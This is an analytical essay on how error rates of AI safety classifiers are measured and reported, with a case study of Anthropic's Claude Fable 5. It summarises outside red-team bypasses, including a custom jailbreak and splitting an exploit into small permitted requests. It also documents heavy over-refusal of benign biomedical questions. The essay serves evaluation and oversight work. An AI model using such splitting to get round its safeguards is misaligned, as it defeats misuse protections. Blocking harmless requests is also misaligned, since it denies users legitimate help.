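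Obradović also assumed that when PCR misses an infection, BinaxNOW is more likely than not to miss it too, because neither test can detect an infection from a swab that picked up no virus. This assumption changed the results only for people without symptoms, lowering the upper bound on sensitivity from 71% to 67%.

For the million exchanges that include mislabelled ones, the same method can't narrow down the sensitivity much, even if the analyst knows that reviewers mislabel exactly 0.1% of harmless exchanges. Anywhere from none to all of the 90 flagged exchanges labelled "harmful" could really be harmful, so the sensitivity could be anywhere from 0% to 90%. The FPR must be between 0.041% and 0.050%.

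#### Labels from another language model

Developers often use a language model to label test items because human review is slow and expensive. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluations either treat these labels as the truth or correct them only by rules of thumb.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared four automated judges with the majority view of human labellers on 596 model answers. It reports precision, recall and accuracy, which are enough to recover the counts. There must have been 270 harmful answers and 326 harmless ones.

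| Judge | Harmful answers recognised | Harmless answers labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 263 (97.4%) | 52 (16.0%) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 175 (64.8%) | 41 (12.6%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 (17.4%) | 3 (0.9%) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 (5.9%) | 2 (0.6%) |

Even the judge with the fewest false alarms mislabelled 0.6% of harmless answers, six times the rate that cut the apparent recall to 8%. These judges are small models, and answers from jailbreak tests are probably harder to judge than ordinary chat, so a stronger model on real traffic should do better. But it would have to do much better before its labels gave a usable estimate of recall.

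Pinterest faces this problem every day when it uses a language model to estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate that if 0.1% of views are of such content, about half of the violations measured by a labeller with an FPR of 0.1% are false. When false positives make up too large a share of the measured level, they correct the estimate with the prevalence formula above, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978.

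The correction works well when the measured outcome is common. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the share of a model's answers that are correct. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity overstates any true score below 75% and understates any above it. In one of the paper's examples, about 200 human-labelled answers are enough to correct the score to within a ten-point interval.

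Correcting for the labeller's errors takes far more human labels when harm is rare. In the million-exchange example, the measured prevalence is 0.11% and the labeller's FPR is 0.10%. If the developer estimates that FPR as 0.09%, the corrected prevalence is twice the true value, and if the estimate is 0.11%, it is zero. Measuring the FPR to within 0.01 percentage points would take about 380,000 harmless exchanges with reliable labels.

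The labeller's errors may also depend on whether the classifier flagged the item. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) re-examines 1,420 cases in which its safety classifier disagreed with a benchmark's labels. The label was wrong in only 3% of the cases where the classifier had flagged an item labelled safe, but much more often where it had not flagged an item labelled unsafe. This matches the pattern in the example, although the re-examination was done by the classifier's developers, who had an interest in blaming the labels.

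Harmful exchanges missed by both the classifier and the labelling model have the opposite effect. Suppose the million exchanges included another 100 harmful ones, so well disguised that both models missed them. Measured recall would still be 90%, but true recall would be 45%.

A judge's error rate on one subject also doesn't reliably predict its error rate on another. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, but better at spotting explicit harm such as violence. Yet *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), which tested automated judges in Chinese, found that one judge, PolyGuard, conflicted with the reference labels on 94.6% of items about violence and terrorism and 32.1% of items about unethical content.

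#### Doing without true labels

Two classifiers can sometimes take the place of a reference standard. *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data* (Evans, 2022) adapts a medical method that estimates both classifiers' error rates from how often they agree. One dataset has five unknowns (two sensitivities, two specificities and the prevalence) but only three free counts, so the estimates depend on priors. A second dataset with a different prevalence adds three free counts and only one unknown, its prevalence, which makes the estimates identifiable.

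Like the calculation with Cohen's kappa, this method fails if the two classifiers tend to make the same mistakes, and Evans advises against pairing two of the same type. Evans's worked example also looks too precise. It uses 150 unlabelled cases to estimate a sensitivity of 89.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. Even with a true label for every case and the same prior, the standard deviation would be about 3.6 points.

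### Traffic that nobody reviewed

When reviewers label only the flagged items, correct labels establish the precision but not the number of misses, as in the brush-biopsy study. Precision is still the figure that researchers usually report when they validate a language model's labels, according to *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026).

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that, when reviewers read only flagged exchanges, no statistical method can give a valid upper limit on misses smaller than the entire unflagged pool. The reviewers would see the same labels even if every unflagged exchange were harmful, so any method would give the same limit, which must therefore be high enough to cover that case.

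#### Scaling up from a partial review

Doctors face the same difficulty when most patients with a normal screening result never have a biopsy. This is called partial verification, and the distortion it causes is verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites one review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals. In another review, 26% of 145 studies had verification bias that their authors did not recognise.

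Begg and Greenes devised the standard correction. It takes the share of diseased patients among those who had a biopsy and applies it to those who didn't, separately for positive and negative test results. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with 500 imaginary patients.

| Scan result | Patients | Biopsies | Diseased among those biopsied | Estimated diseased among all |
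|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among only the patients with biopsies, the scan's sensitivity is 50/55, or 91%, and its specificity is 58%. After the correction, the sensitivity is 67/117, or 57%, and the specificity is 91%. The scan is poor at finding disease and good at identifying patients without it, the reverse of how it looks in the uncorrected figures.

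The correction assumes that biopsies are missing at random, meaning that among patients with the same scan result, doctors are no more likely to biopsy the diseased ones. AI companies could easily break this assumption, for example by reviewing unflagged exchanges that users had reported. If reviewers read 1,000 of these and found five of the ten misses in the million-exchange example, the correction would scale those five up to about 5,000 misses and give a sensitivity of 2%.

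Even with a random sample, the estimate is unstable when reviewers find very few misses. In the scan example, finding one diseased patient instead of two among the 40 raises the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%, and finding none raises it to 100%. Cronin and Vickers cite a published study of a cervical cancer test that found no false negatives and so reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. A single false negative would have reduced that figure to 70%.

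A safety classifier is an extreme case of this. Suppose reviewers read a random 10,000 of the 999,500 unflagged exchanges. There is a 90% chance that they find none of the ten misses, which makes the corrected sensitivity 100%. If they find one, the corrected sensitivity is 47%, so the correction can't give an answer near the true sensitivity of 90%.

#### How much a clean audit can prove

An upper limit on the misses is more useful here than an estimate. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari use the exact form of the rule of three to put an upper limit on the share of unflagged exchanges that are harmful, then multiply that limit by the size of the unflagged pool. If reviewers find no harm in 10,000 randomly chosen exchanges, the upper 95% limit is 0.03%, or 299 misses in the whole pool. With 90 true positives, the sensitivity could be as low as 90/389, or 23%.

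| Unflagged exchanges reviewed, no harm found | Most misses possible | Lowest sensitivity | Chance of finding none when there are ten misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,990 | 3% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 299 | 23% | 90% |
| 100,000 | 30 | 75% | 35% |

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove that choosing exchanges more cleverly cannot greatly reduce the number of labels needed. To rule out m misses in a pool, any valid audit needs a number of labels roughly proportional to the pool size divided by m.

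These limits assume that the audit labels contain no errors. If a language model does the audit and wrongly labels 0.1% of harmless exchanges, it will label about ten of the 10,000 exchanges harmful, probably all of them wrongly. Scaling those up gives about 1,000 misses and a sensitivity of 8%, as in the fully labelled example. If the labeller instead recognises only half of real harm, an audit that finds none allows for twice as many misses, and the sensitivity could be as low as 13%.

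Developers can make an audit more efficient by sampling suspicious exchanges more often and giving each one less weight in the estimate. Dobi and colleagues do this with risk scores from other safety models, which increased the share of violations in their samples by a factor of 6 to 11. Every item keeps some chance of selection, so the estimate stays valid even if the scores are poor. But favouring high scores too strongly makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation, very aggressive weighting made the interval 2.9 times as wide as moderate weighting did. This happened because the sample contained few low-scoring items, which for a misuse classifier would be the attacks that look most innocent, and each one counted for so much.

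### Requests that get no verdict

A 2×2 table has no cell for requests the classifier doesn't answer. *BioFirewall* (Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026), a paper on screening genome-editing plans, tested whether language models could recognise toxins from protein sequences. The test set had 482 "toxin proxies" (safe stand-ins for dangerous sequences) and 362 benign sequences.

Claude Sonnet 5 declined to judge 399 of the toxin proxies and 136 of the benign sequences. Of the 309 sequences it judged, it flagged two toxin proxies and no benign sequences. Its error rates therefore depend almost entirely on how the researchers count the refusals. The table also shows Claude Opus 4.8, which refused less often.

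| Treatment of refusals | Sonnet 5 recall | Sonnet 5 FPR | Opus 4.8 recall | Opus 4.8 FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 2.4% | 0% | 28.1% | 1.5% |
| Counted as flags | 83.2% | 37.6% | 83.0% | 8.0% |
| Counted as no flag | 0.4% | 0% | 6.6% | 1.4% |

A developer could truthfully report either a 0% FPR or an 83% recall for Sonnet 5, depending on which metric it wanted to advertise. But the two figures come from different rows, so reporting them together would describe a classifier that doesn't exist.

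How to count a refusal depends on what the surrounding system does next. If the system stops the request, the refusal works as a flag, and a scientist with a benign sequence is blocked 37.6% of the time. If it lets the request through, the refusal counts as no flag. Refusals could safely be left out only if they were unrelated to the danger, but Sonnet 5 refused toxin proxies 2.2 times as often as benign sequences, and for Opus 4.8 the ratio was 11.5. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues add that counting refusals as flags doesn't prove that a model has assessed the sequence.

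Technical failures change the denominator too. In a smaller test of 200 sequences, 100 of them benign, the model DeepSeek-v4-flash had no recorded response for 65. Its 12 false positives gave an FPR of 18% among the benign sequences it answered and 12% among all 100. *Who Judges the Judges?* reports 625 answers from one automated judge that couldn't be classified as safe or unsafe, and it also leaves out items whose reference label was in dispute. Disputed items are probably the hardest, so leaving them out likely makes the judges look more accurate than they are.

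A simple remedy from medical research is to give inconclusive results their own row in the table. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* does this for a breast cancer test, using a table with three rows. If AI developers added a row for refusals and failures, readers could calculate the rates under any convention for counting them.

The effective denominator can also be much smaller than the number of test cases. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues' own screening system refused none of 288 legitimate research plans. If the plans were independent, the upper 95% limit on its false-refusal rate would be 1.03%. But all 288 came from three templates, and 280 of them differed only in the name of the gene. Treating each template as one trial raises the limit to 63.2%. The researchers report both limits, and the second is closer to what the test can show about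 other kinds of plan.

### From a test set to real traffic

A recall figure from a set of test attacks and a flag rate from ordinary traffic, like the two that Sharma and colleagues published, belong to different tables. Combining them requires this assumption:

P(flag | harmful, real traffic) = P(flag | harmful, test set)

The assumption holds if the harmful test items are a random sample of the harmful items in real traffic, which red-team attacks are not. It can also hold for other test sets if the classifier catches each type of attack at the same rate in the test set as in real traffic, and the types occur in the same proportions in both.

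Researchers often make this assumption without stating it. Evans calls it reasonable, and expects a diagnostic test's accuracy to change little over time or between groups of people. The BinaxNOW data are a counterexample. Measured against PCR, the test had an apparent sensitivity of 84.6% in the authorisation study. At the community testing site, it was 81.9% for people with symptoms and 68.8% for people without. Obradović warns against applying results from severely ill patients to the screening of people without symptoms.

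AI classifiers can vary much more than that. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that the model with the highest score on public benchmark prompts, 91.0%, scored 33.8% on new prompts.

A drop of that size would greatly increase the estimate of missed harm. Suppose a company reviews the 500 flags in the million-exchange example and confirms 90 true positives. If it assumes the 90% recall from its test set, it will infer 100 harmful exchanges and ten misses. If recall on real traffic is only 34%, there were about 265 harmful exchanges and 175 misses. The FPR is 0.041% in both cases.

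A developer can make its recall easier to apply to real traffic by reporting it separately for each type of attack. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of plain requests for harmful help and 50% of disguised ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its recall is 72.5%. A reader who believes that 95% of real misuse is undisguised would get a recall of about 93%, and one who believes that most of it is disguised would get a figure closer to 50%. Both have to assume that the classifier catches each type as often in real traffic as in the test, and that the test set includes every type that matters.

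## Claude Fable 5: company figures against outside tests

Anthropic published several partial figures about Claude Fable 5's classifiers in 2026, and outside researchers tested the model within weeks of its release. Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered a fallback, while the researchers got refusals on up to 99.4% of the questions in a test. These figures can both be right because Anthropic counted sessions, the researchers counted questions, and the sessions and questions covered different subjects.

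### What Anthropic reported from June to September

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's answers to train a competitor). The *System Card* (2026) adds a fourth subject, the development of frontier AI models. The company suspended access on 12 June, after the US government imposed export controls, and restored it on 1 July with a new cyber classifier. It replaced the biology classifier in August and released Fable 5.1 in September.

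| Date | What Anthropic reported | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fallbacks in under 5% of sessions | Share of harmless sessions interrupted (under about 5%) | Precision, missed harm, rates by subject |
| 30 June | One bypass technique blocked in over 99% of cases | Sensitivity to that technique | Sensitivity to everything else |
| 30 June | More benign coding and debugging requests flagged | Direction of the change | Its size, and the rate before and after |
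| 7 August | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | New fallbacks as a share of old ones (about 15%) | The level, and which flags disappeared |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 causes significantly fewer cyber false positives than Fable 5 at launch | Order of the two models | Rate on ordinary traffic |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1's classifiers catch all the harmful cyber examples in a test | Sensitivity on that test | Sensitivity to real misuse |

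The June figure is a flag rate. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that it includes correct blocks, so it sets an upper limit on disruption to users but does not measure the false-positive rate (FPR). Anthropic's launch announcement attributed the figure to "early data", so the sessions must date from before the general release, and early testers may have asked about different subjects than the public did later. The limit also soon went out of date, because the cyber classifier that Anthropic added on 1 July flags more benign requests. The share of sessions with a fallback could have risen above 5% that month.

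The August figure, an 85% cut, is relative, but Anthropic also describes the starting point in words, as "almost all biology queries blocked". If "almost all" means 90% to 100%, and the cut applies to the same queries, between 13.5% and 15% of biology queries still triggered a fallback after the update.

The cut in biology fallbacks doesn't measure how many harmful requests the new classifier misses. Suppose the old classifier caused 1,000 biology fallbacks, ten of them on harmful requests. If the new one causes 150, those could include all ten harmful requests or none. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gives no rate.

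For Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) compares the models' block rates on two kinds of defensive work, secure coding and finding vulnerabilities. The samples came from cyber-related traffic that a language model had labelled, so the rates don't apply to ordinary sessions.

Part of the improvement comes from a change in policy. Fable 5.1 lets everyone search source code for vulnerabilities but still blocks the same search in compiled programs, where attackers have more to gain. Allowing these requests reduces the number of blocks even if the classifier is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

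The over-refusal rates in both system cards do not measure the classifiers' FPR. On benign requests about sensitive subjects, Fable 5 refused 0.01% through the API and 0.49% on claude.ai, while Fable 5.1 refused 0% and 0.34%. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without its production classifiers, so its rates describe only the model's own refusals. The claude.ai test of Fable 5 ran with classifiers and model switching on, but if Opus 4.8 answered a harmless request after a fallback, the test did not count a refusal.

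### From sessions to requests

A session counts towards the 5% if at least one of its requests triggers a fallback. If every session contains n requests and a share s of sessions is flagged, the share of requests flagged is between s/n (one flagged request in each flagged session) and s (every request in those sessions flagged).

With 20 requests in every session, flags in 5% of sessions mean that between 0.25% and 5% of requests are flagged. If each request were flagged independently, the rate would be 0.26%, close to the minimum. In practice flags probably cluster, because someone who asks one question about viruses is likely to ask another.

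Commentators sometimes skip this conversion. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, wrote that the safeguards fire "something like 5% of the time on your natural set of queries". That figure is the top of the range, and it could be 20 times too high for someone with long sessions.

The maximum of 5% also depends on all sessions being the same length. Suppose flagged sessions contain 200 requests and the others contain ten, for an average of about 20. If every request in the flagged sessions triggered a fallback, 51% of all requests would trigger one. This is an extreme case, but long sessions have more chances to set off a classifier, so the flagged ones are probably longer than average.

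### What the catch rates cover

The figure of over 99% from 30 June is the classifier's sensitivity to one attack, a technique that Amazon researchers had found for getting Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. If one in 100 real misuse attempts used that technique, the classifier's overall sensitivity could be anywhere from about 1% to almost 100%.

It is also unclear whether the blocked requests should count as harmful. Anthropic describes what the technique obtained as routine defensive security work, and found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. A reader who accepts that description could label the requests harmless, which would make more than 99% of them false positives.

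Sensitivity also depends on the unit counted. In a test of Fable 5 on ExploitBench, where a model tries to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, or 99.3%. But Anthropic reports that the flag came after an average of 27 turns, so the model had often done a good deal of work by then. The 410 attempts also covered only 41 vulnerabilities, so the effective sample is smaller than 410.

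Outside testers got different results depending on how hard they tried. An unnamed partner sent harmful single-turn cyber requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, developed its own jailbreak in a few hours and used it to get answers to single-turn requests about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model to complete several steps of an attack, but not reliably a whole attack. The partner's 0% is a poor estimate of the miss rate against someone who can invent a new attack.

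Anthropic's automated attacker, which can rewind a conversation after a block, got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short cyber tasks and Opus 4.8, with its default safeguards, to complete 57%. This is good evidence that Fable 5's safeguards are much stronger, but many of the tasks were simple, and the 5% is an attack success rate, not a miss rate.

Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged every harmful example in Anthropic's coverage test. By the rule of three, a perfect score would put sensitivity to examples of that kind at 97% or more if the test had 100 independent examples, and at 99.7% or more if it had 1,000. In an outside test, the security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. The attacker got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones, so by the same rule its true success rate on harmful questions could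 still be up to about 3%.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, found a way around Fable 5.1 that is hard to record in a 2×2 table. Its testers split attacks into small requests that Anthropic's policy allows, such as fixing a flaw or explaining how a type of flaw works. In four sessions they obtained a working exploit, after a weaker model had supplied the critical steps. The classifier made no mistakes in those sessions if each request is counted separately, but it missed four attacks if each task is counted as a whole. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results on their own.

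### Refusals on biomedical questions

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, July 2026) reports how often Fable 5 refused questions from eight public tests and compares the model with Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5. The table gives the results for the four text-only tests.

| Test | Subject | Fable 5 refused | Highest rate among the other models |
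|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical licensing questions | 222 of 1,273 (17.4%) | 0.4% |
| PubMedQA | Questions about research abstracts | 200 of 1,000 (20.0%) | 0.0% |
| MedXpertQA Text | Specialist exam questions | 305 of 2,450 (12.4%) | 0.3% |
| RareBench | Diagnosis of rare diseases | 1,115 of 1,122 (99.4%) | 0.0% |

Almost nobody would call a licensing-exam question harmful, so these refusal rates are close to false-positive rates on each test. Sampling error is too small to explain the gap from 5%, since the 95% interval for MedQA runs from roughly 15% to 20%. Okonkwo and colleagues ran each question only once, so they couldn't check whether Fable 5 would refuse the same questions again.

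Fable 5 refused basic-science questions much more often than other questions. Step 1 of the licensing exam, which covers basic science, accounted for 92.3% of the MedQA questions it refused and 45.1% of those it answered. These shares imply that it refused 205 of 679 Step 1 questions (30%) and 17 of the other 594 (3%). The split was nearly the same on a set of specialist questions with images, where it refused 20 of 70 basic-science questions (29%) and 12 of the other 330 (4%).

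Okonkwo and colleagues were puzzled that the refusals were hard blocks. Anthropic had said that Opus 4.8 would answer flagged requests, yet the API listed Fable 5 as the model in all 1,945 refusals across the eight tests. According to the system card, the fallback to Opus 4.8 is automatic in Anthropic's apps, but the API blocks the request and returns a reason unless the developer has switched the fallback on. A false positive therefore gives an app user a somewhat worse answer, but can leave an API user with no answer at all.

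They also suggest that a classifier that blocks exam questions is acting well outside its stated scope of preventing dual-use research. But Anthropic said in the launch announcement that Fable 5 would, for now, fall back on most requests related to biology and chemistry. Blocking many of the exam questions was therefore roughly what the company had announced, even though the questions were harmless.

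#### An inconsistency in the RareBench figures

To test whether the wording of the RareBench prompt caused the refusals, the researchers resent all 1,115 refused cases without the instruction to act as a clinical support system. Fable 5 answered 104 and refused the other 1,011, so the wording explains few of the refusals.

Okonkwo and colleagues argue that the kind of disease best predicts refusal, and give refusal rates for RareBench's four collections.

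| Collection | Cases | Printed refusal rate | Implied refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAMEDIS | 624 | 99.7% | 622 |
| LIRICAL | 369 | 85.4% | 315 |
| HMS | 82 | 48.8% | 40 |
| MME | 40 | 85.0% | 34 |
| Total | 1,115 | | 1,011 |

They attribute these rates to the original prompt, but the totals exactly match the rerun. The original run had 1,115 refusals among 1,122 cases. The pattern therefore shows which refusals disappeared when the prompt changed, and can't show which cases Fable 5 was likely to refuse in the first place.

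The original rates can still be bounded. Only seven cases in that run were not refused. All 82 HMS cases in the table had been refused, so even if all seven exceptions were HMS cases, the original HMS refusal rate was at least 82/89, or 92%, compared with the printed figure of 48.8%. The headline rate of 99.4% is unaffected.

### Reconciling the two pictures by subject

The overall share of sessions with a fallback is an average over subjects:

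overall rate = sum over subjects of (share of sessions × fallback rate in that subject)

The fallbacks in any one subject cannot exceed the total. If 90% of biology sessions and 5% of all sessions triggered a fallback, biology made up at most 5%/0.9, or 5.6%, of sessions.

| Biology sessions with a fallback | Largest share of sessions that biology can have |
|---|---|
| 99.4% | 5.0% |
| 90% | 5.6% |
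| 50% | 10% |
| 17.4% | 28.7% |

It is plausible that biology makes up less than 5.6% of sessions, since Anthropic promotes these models mainly for coding and knowledge work, as in the announcement quoted in MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 With Lower Costs and Fewer False Positives* (2026). The true limit is lower, because the other classifiers also cause fallbacks. If they accounted for two of the five percentage points, biology could make up at most 3.3% of sessions.

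The MedQA refusal rate of 17.4% looks much too low to fit with "almost all biology queries blocked". One reason is that many MedQA questions are about treating patients, and Fable 5 rarely refused those. The rate is also for sessions with a single question. If each question independently had a 17.4% chance of being refused, 85% of ten-question sessions would contain at least one refusal. Real refusals would cluster by topic, so the figure for a medical student's study session would probably be below 85%, but it could easily be several times 17.4%.

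The overall rate from an outside test depends just as much on the mix of subjects. In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous probe from June, Fable 5 blocked 43 of 120 academic questions, or 36%. The rate was 0% in mathematics and 100% in high-school biology. Four of the eight subjects had no blocks, and leaving them out would have doubled the overall rate to 72%. The mix also matters in Okonkwo and colleagues' test, where Fable 5 refused 28% of all questions but only 15% of those outside RareBench.

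By the same arithmetic, the August update's effect on the overall rate depends on how much of that rate biology caused. If biology caused 4.5 of the five percentage points, and sessions with a biology fallback fell by 85%, the overall rate would have dropped from 5% to about 1.2%. If biology caused only one point, it would have dropped to about 4.2%. In both cases, biologists would notice a large improvement that programmers would not.

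### The safety margin

Anthropic's classifiers block some probably benign requests on purpose, as a safety margin. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, which partly explains why the 5% figure is more than ten times the 0.38-point rise in refusals that Anthropic measured for its 2025 chemical-weapons filter.

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. An attacker who finds a weak bypass may get answers only to requests inside the margin, which are unlikely to be dangerous, while the classifier still blocks seriously harmful ones. Anthropic classes the Amazon technique as a weak bypass of this kind.

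How many false positives the margin creates depends on what a reader counts as harmless. In a post about the cyber safeguards, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

- Prohibited use, such as writing ransomware, which the classifiers should always block.
- High-risk dual use, such as penetration testing (authorised attacks that test a system's defences), which they block for now because Anthropic can't tell professionals from criminals.
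- Low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, which Anthropic does not consider "highly concerning" but of which it still blocks "a large fraction".
- Benign use, such as debugging, which the classifiers are not meant to block.

Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 cyber requests and blocks all 50 prohibited ones, 148 of 150 high-risk ones, 80 of 200 low-risk ones and 30 of 600 benign ones. These invented numbers show how much a classifier's error rates depend on how the requests are labelled.

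| Requests counted as harmful | FPR | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited only | 27% | 100% | 16% |
| Prohibited and high-risk | 14% | 99% | 64% |
| Prohibited, high-risk and low-risk | 5% | 70% | 90% |
| Prohibited and high-risk, with low-risk left out of the test | 5% | 99% | 87% |

The classifier behaves the same way in every row. Counting low-risk requests as harmful rather than harmless cuts the FPR from 14% to 5%, but it also lowers the sensitivity from 99% to 70%, because the classifier lets most of those requests through. A developer can report both an FPR of 5% and a sensitivity of 99% only by leaving the low-risk requests out. Leaving them out may be reasonable in a test of clear cases, but security professionals most need to know the block rate for these requests.

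Anthropic doesn't use the term "false positive" consistently. Its definition for Fable 5.1 leaves out deliberate blocks, but in its August post on biology, Anthropic counts very low-risk requests inside the margin as false positives. The two models' false-positive figures are comparable only if both use the same definition.

### Why Anthropic accepted the false positives

Anthropic's main reason is the risk of catastrophic misuse, since it judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor biological capabilities they couldn't find elsewhere. If H is the harm from missing a harmful request and C is the harm from a false alarm, blocking is worthwhile whenever the probability that a request is harmful is above C/(C + H). If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, that threshold is about 0.01%, so a developer would block even requests that are 99.9% likely to be innocent.

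The company also argues that harmful and beneficial biology are hard to tell apart. Scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril after isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash, and they have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. Someone planning a weapon can disguise a request as such research, so a classifier that allows all of this research would also allow the disguised requests.

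The broad biology classifier also let Anthropic release Fable 5 to everyone except biologists while it worked on a more precise one. Anthropic estimates that waiting for the better classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Avoiding that delay is a strong justification from the point of view of programmers and writers, who rarely ask about biology, but for biologists it mostly explains why they had to wait. Even after the August update, Anthropic said that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research.

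The fallback makes each mistake less serious, since Anthropic considers an answer from Opus 4.8 far better than a refusal. That is true for someone who wants homework help, but less so for a researcher who chose Fable 5 because Opus 4.8 wasn't good enough. API users don't get this benefit unless they switch the fallback on.

These are good reasons to tolerate a high false-positive rate, but not to leave it unpublished. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to help it find false positives, so it has the data to review a sample of fallbacks in each subject and count how many were mistakes.

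## Which extra figure narrows the range most

Any developer that keeps its traffic, as Anthropic does for 30 days, could publish other figures besides a catch rate. Some take little work and would help readers a lot. Others take weeks but are the only way to learn about harm the classifier missed.

### Adding one figure at a time

Suppose a developer reports only that its classifier flags 90% of test attacks, then adds other figures one by one. The table shows what a reader could conclude about the million-exchange example, assuming that at most 1% of exchanges are harmful and that the classifier flags harmful exchanges at least as often as harmless ones.

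| Figure added | FPR on traffic | Precision on traffic | Harmful exchanges missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% recall on test attacks | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% | 0 to 10,000 |
| Flag rate of 0.05% | 0% to 0.05% | 0% to 100% | 0 to 9,995 |
| Precision of 18%, from reviewed flags | 0.0410% to 0.0414% | 18% | 0 to 9,910 |
| Number of harmless test items | No change | No change | No change |
| Audit of 10,000 random unflagged exchanges that finds no harm | 0.0410% | 18% | 0 to 299 (95% confidence) |

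Reporting the flag rate narrows the range of possible false positive rates the most, and it takes almost no extra work because the system already records its flags. The flag rate is also of little use to an attacker, who can't tell from an overall rate which requests get through.

A flag rate for each subject would be even better, because it would also put an upper limit on the FPR for groups such as chemists. Publishing these rates would show attackers which subjects the classifier flags most often, though they could find that out by asking a few questions.

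Precision narrows the FPR range further, by a factor of about 120, but only if the developer also publishes the flag rate. If the developer publishes only the 18% precision, there could be up to 10,000 true positives and about 45,600 false positives, so the FPR could be as high as 4.6%.

The developer can estimate precision by reviewing a random sample of the flags. If reviewers read 100 of the 500 and find 18 harmful exchanges, the 95% interval for precision is about 11% to 27%, which puts the FPR between 0.037% and 0.044%. At 15 minutes per exchange, one person could finish the review in about three days. The main objection to such a review is users' privacy. An attacker could learn from the precision figure roughly how much misuse the company catches, but not how to avoid being caught.

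The number of harmless test items changes nothing in the table because it describes a test set, not traffic. But readers need it to interpret a false-positive claim about that test set. If a developer reports no false positives on its harmless prompts, the upper 95% limit on the FPR is 3% with 100 prompts and 0.05% with 6,000. The developer has no good reason to omit the number, since it already knows it and attackers can't use it.

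#### The price of limiting missed harm

Of these disclosures, only an audit of unflagged traffic usefully bounds the amount of missed harm. The 90% recall implies ten misses only if real misuse is as easy to catch as the test attacks. If recall on real misuse were 34%, there would be about 175 misses.

To rule out 175 misses with 95% confidence, reviewers would have to read about 17,000 random unflagged exchanges and find none harmful. At a minute each, this would take one person about seven weeks. If there were only ten misses, the audit would have an 84% chance of finding none.

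Publishing a large number of misses could help attackers by suggesting that attempts often succeed, and publishing examples would show them how. The company can fix the weaknesses the examples reveal, then publish the total without the examples.

Recall, especially by type of attack, is probably the most useful of all these figures to an attacker.

The best figure to ask for depends on the decision it will inform. A customer worried about interruptions should start with the flag rate, while a biosecurity official would learn more from the audit.

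### What outsiders can learn from harmless prompts

Outsiders can estimate the FPR without waiting for the developer by sending harmless prompts to the product and counting how many it blocks. The next table shows how many prompts in a row must get through to support a given upper limit on the FPR with 95% confidence.

| FPR below | Prompts needed with no blocks | Chance that the example's classifier blocks none |
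|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 98% |
| 1% | 299 | 88% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 29% |
| 0.05% | 5,990 | 9% |

Supporting an FPR below 0.05% requires about 6,000 prompts without a block. The example's classifier meets that standard, with an FPR of 0.041%, but it would still have a 91% chance of blocking at least one of the 6,000 prompts and failing the test.

A tester can allow for a few blocks by sending more prompts. One block in about 9,500 prompts still supports an upper limit of 0.05%, as do two blocks in about 12,600. But the tester would need about 360,000 prompts to have an 80% chance of showing that an FPR of 0.041% is below 0.05%.

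It takes far fewer questions to show that a classifier often blocks harmless questions than to show that it rarely does. If a classifier blocks 5% of harmless biology questions, a tester who asks 59 of them has a 95% chance of seeing at least one block. In outside tests of Fable 5, refusal rates on some subjects were so high that a few hundred questions were more than enough to detect them.

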